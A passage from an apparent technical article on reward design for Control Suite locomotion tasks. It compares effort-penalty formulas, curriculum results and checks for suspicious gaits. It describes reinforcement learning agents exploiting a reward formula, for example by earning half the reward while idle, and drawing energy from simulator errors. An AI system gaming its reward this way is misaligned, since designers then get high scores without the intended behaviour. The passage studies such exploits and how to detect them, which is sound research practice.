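|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spin | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Walker run | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Cheetah run | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Reacher, easy | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Finger turn, easy | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

In finger spin, the finger has to keep an object spinning. The comparison agents didn't learn this task at all, while the curriculum produced nearly perfect performance. In the easy turning task, the finger has to turn the object to a target. This was the only task where the curriculum lowered the task reward.

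Freitag and colleagues give the effort term as minus the sum of the absolute actions, which doesn't fit these scores. That term is never positive, so with w = 0.5 the combined reward couldn't exceed 0.5, and a finger that never spins the object couldn't score 0.46. The results would fit an effort score that runs from 1 for idle motors to 0 for full torque. If they used that score, the averages imply an effort score of 0.855 for the comparison agents and 0.786 for the curriculum agents. The curriculum agents would then have done more of the task by using more torque.

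The next table shows how four designs change a reward that originally runs from 0 to 1, for a body with six motors. "Fails" means a task reward of 0.

| Design | Perfect, half torque | Perfect, full torque | Fails, idle | Fails, full torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by the suite's small-control factor | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract half the average squared action | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
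| Freitag and colleagues' formula as printed | −1.00 | −2.50 | 0 | −3.00 |
| Average with an effort score from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Subtracting an effort penalty can push the reward below 0, and with the printed formula the range also depends on the number of motors. For the dog's 38 motors, the lowest reward would be −19 per step. Averaging the task and effort terms keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but a body that stays idle scores 500 points, as many as one that does the task perfectly at full torque. Multiplying by the suite's effort factor keeps the same range and gives no reward for failure, but it only weakly encourages saving effort.

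It is unclear how much the penalty reduces task performance, because Freitag and colleagues give no Control Suite results for agents trained without it. DDPG's 2018 scores on the same 12 tasks average 0.86 per step, well above 0.594, but DDPG had 50 times as many training steps. The four ManiSkill robot-arm tasks are more informative. With w = 0.25, the curriculum agents succeeded in 97.6% of attempts, compared with 62.1% for the comparison agents, so a mild penalty reduced the curriculum agents' success only slightly. With w = 0.75, both groups failed almost completely.

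### Exploits, odd gaits and physics errors

An agent that earns half the maximum reward by staying idle is exploiting the reward formula, which the designer can change. If an agent exploits the physics, the designer needs a different fix. The simulator computes motion in small time steps, which introduces errors, and an agent may learn to draw energy from them. Tassa and colleagues call this Sims' Law, after a 1994 paper in which Karl Sims warned that evolving virtual creatures would find any such error. Smaller time steps make the simulation more stable but slower.

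A researcher can check whether a high-scoring gait depends on a numerical error by rerunning the trained policy with a smaller physics time step and the same action rate. If the average score over many episodes falls sharply, the gait probably depends on such an error; if the score stays about the same, the reward itself probably permits the gait. The reward appears to permit full-torque gaits on the walker and quadruped, since it does not penalize effort.

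*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) reports odd gaits in the suite's 56-joint humanoid. The paper uses its own tasks, most with a reward proportional to forward speed, and ends an episode when anything but a foot touches the floor. Without that rule, the agent TD-MPC2 fell into "highly unrealistic behavior". With it, TD-MPC2 earned about the same returns as a second agent that had first learned to track recordings of human movement, but the 46 participants in a study broadly preferred the second agent's movements. The suite's own humanoid tasks have no contact rule and rely on the height and upright scores to discourage crawling or rolling.

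### Checks that a reader can run

The simplest check is to log every term of the reward at each step, along with the raw height, tilt, speed and actions. Videos show behaviour that the reward terms don't measure. A researcher should choose the episodes at random, or take the worst, middle and best by score, since a single good episode can hide frequent failures. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, includes a guide for people comparing videos of the suite's walker. The guide covers speed, torso height, the greatest distance between the feet, and whether one leg drags the other, as well as falling, shaking and unsteady standing.

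Effort and speed should also be measured. The share of actions near −1 and 1 shows how far a policy relies on extreme torques. If the action range is split into 11 equal bins, a policy that used all torques equally often would have 18% of its actions in the two outer bins. van Marum and colleagues also measure energy per metre, by multiplying each motor's torque by its turning speed, adding up the results over time and dividing by the distance travelled. They compare that distance with the distance expected at the commanded speed. At 40 steps per second, a walker that holds the walk task's 1 metre per second for 1,000 steps covers 25 metres. If it covers 60 metres in the same time, it is running, but it gets the same score.

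Finally, a researcher can vary the target speed, which requires no new training if speeds were logged. Two cheetahs that run at 10 and 14 metres per second both earn 1,000 points in the original task, but with a target of 20 they would earn 500 and 700. Training new agents at several targets takes longer, but it shows whether the method can produce both slow and fast gaits or only the one that the original target favoured.
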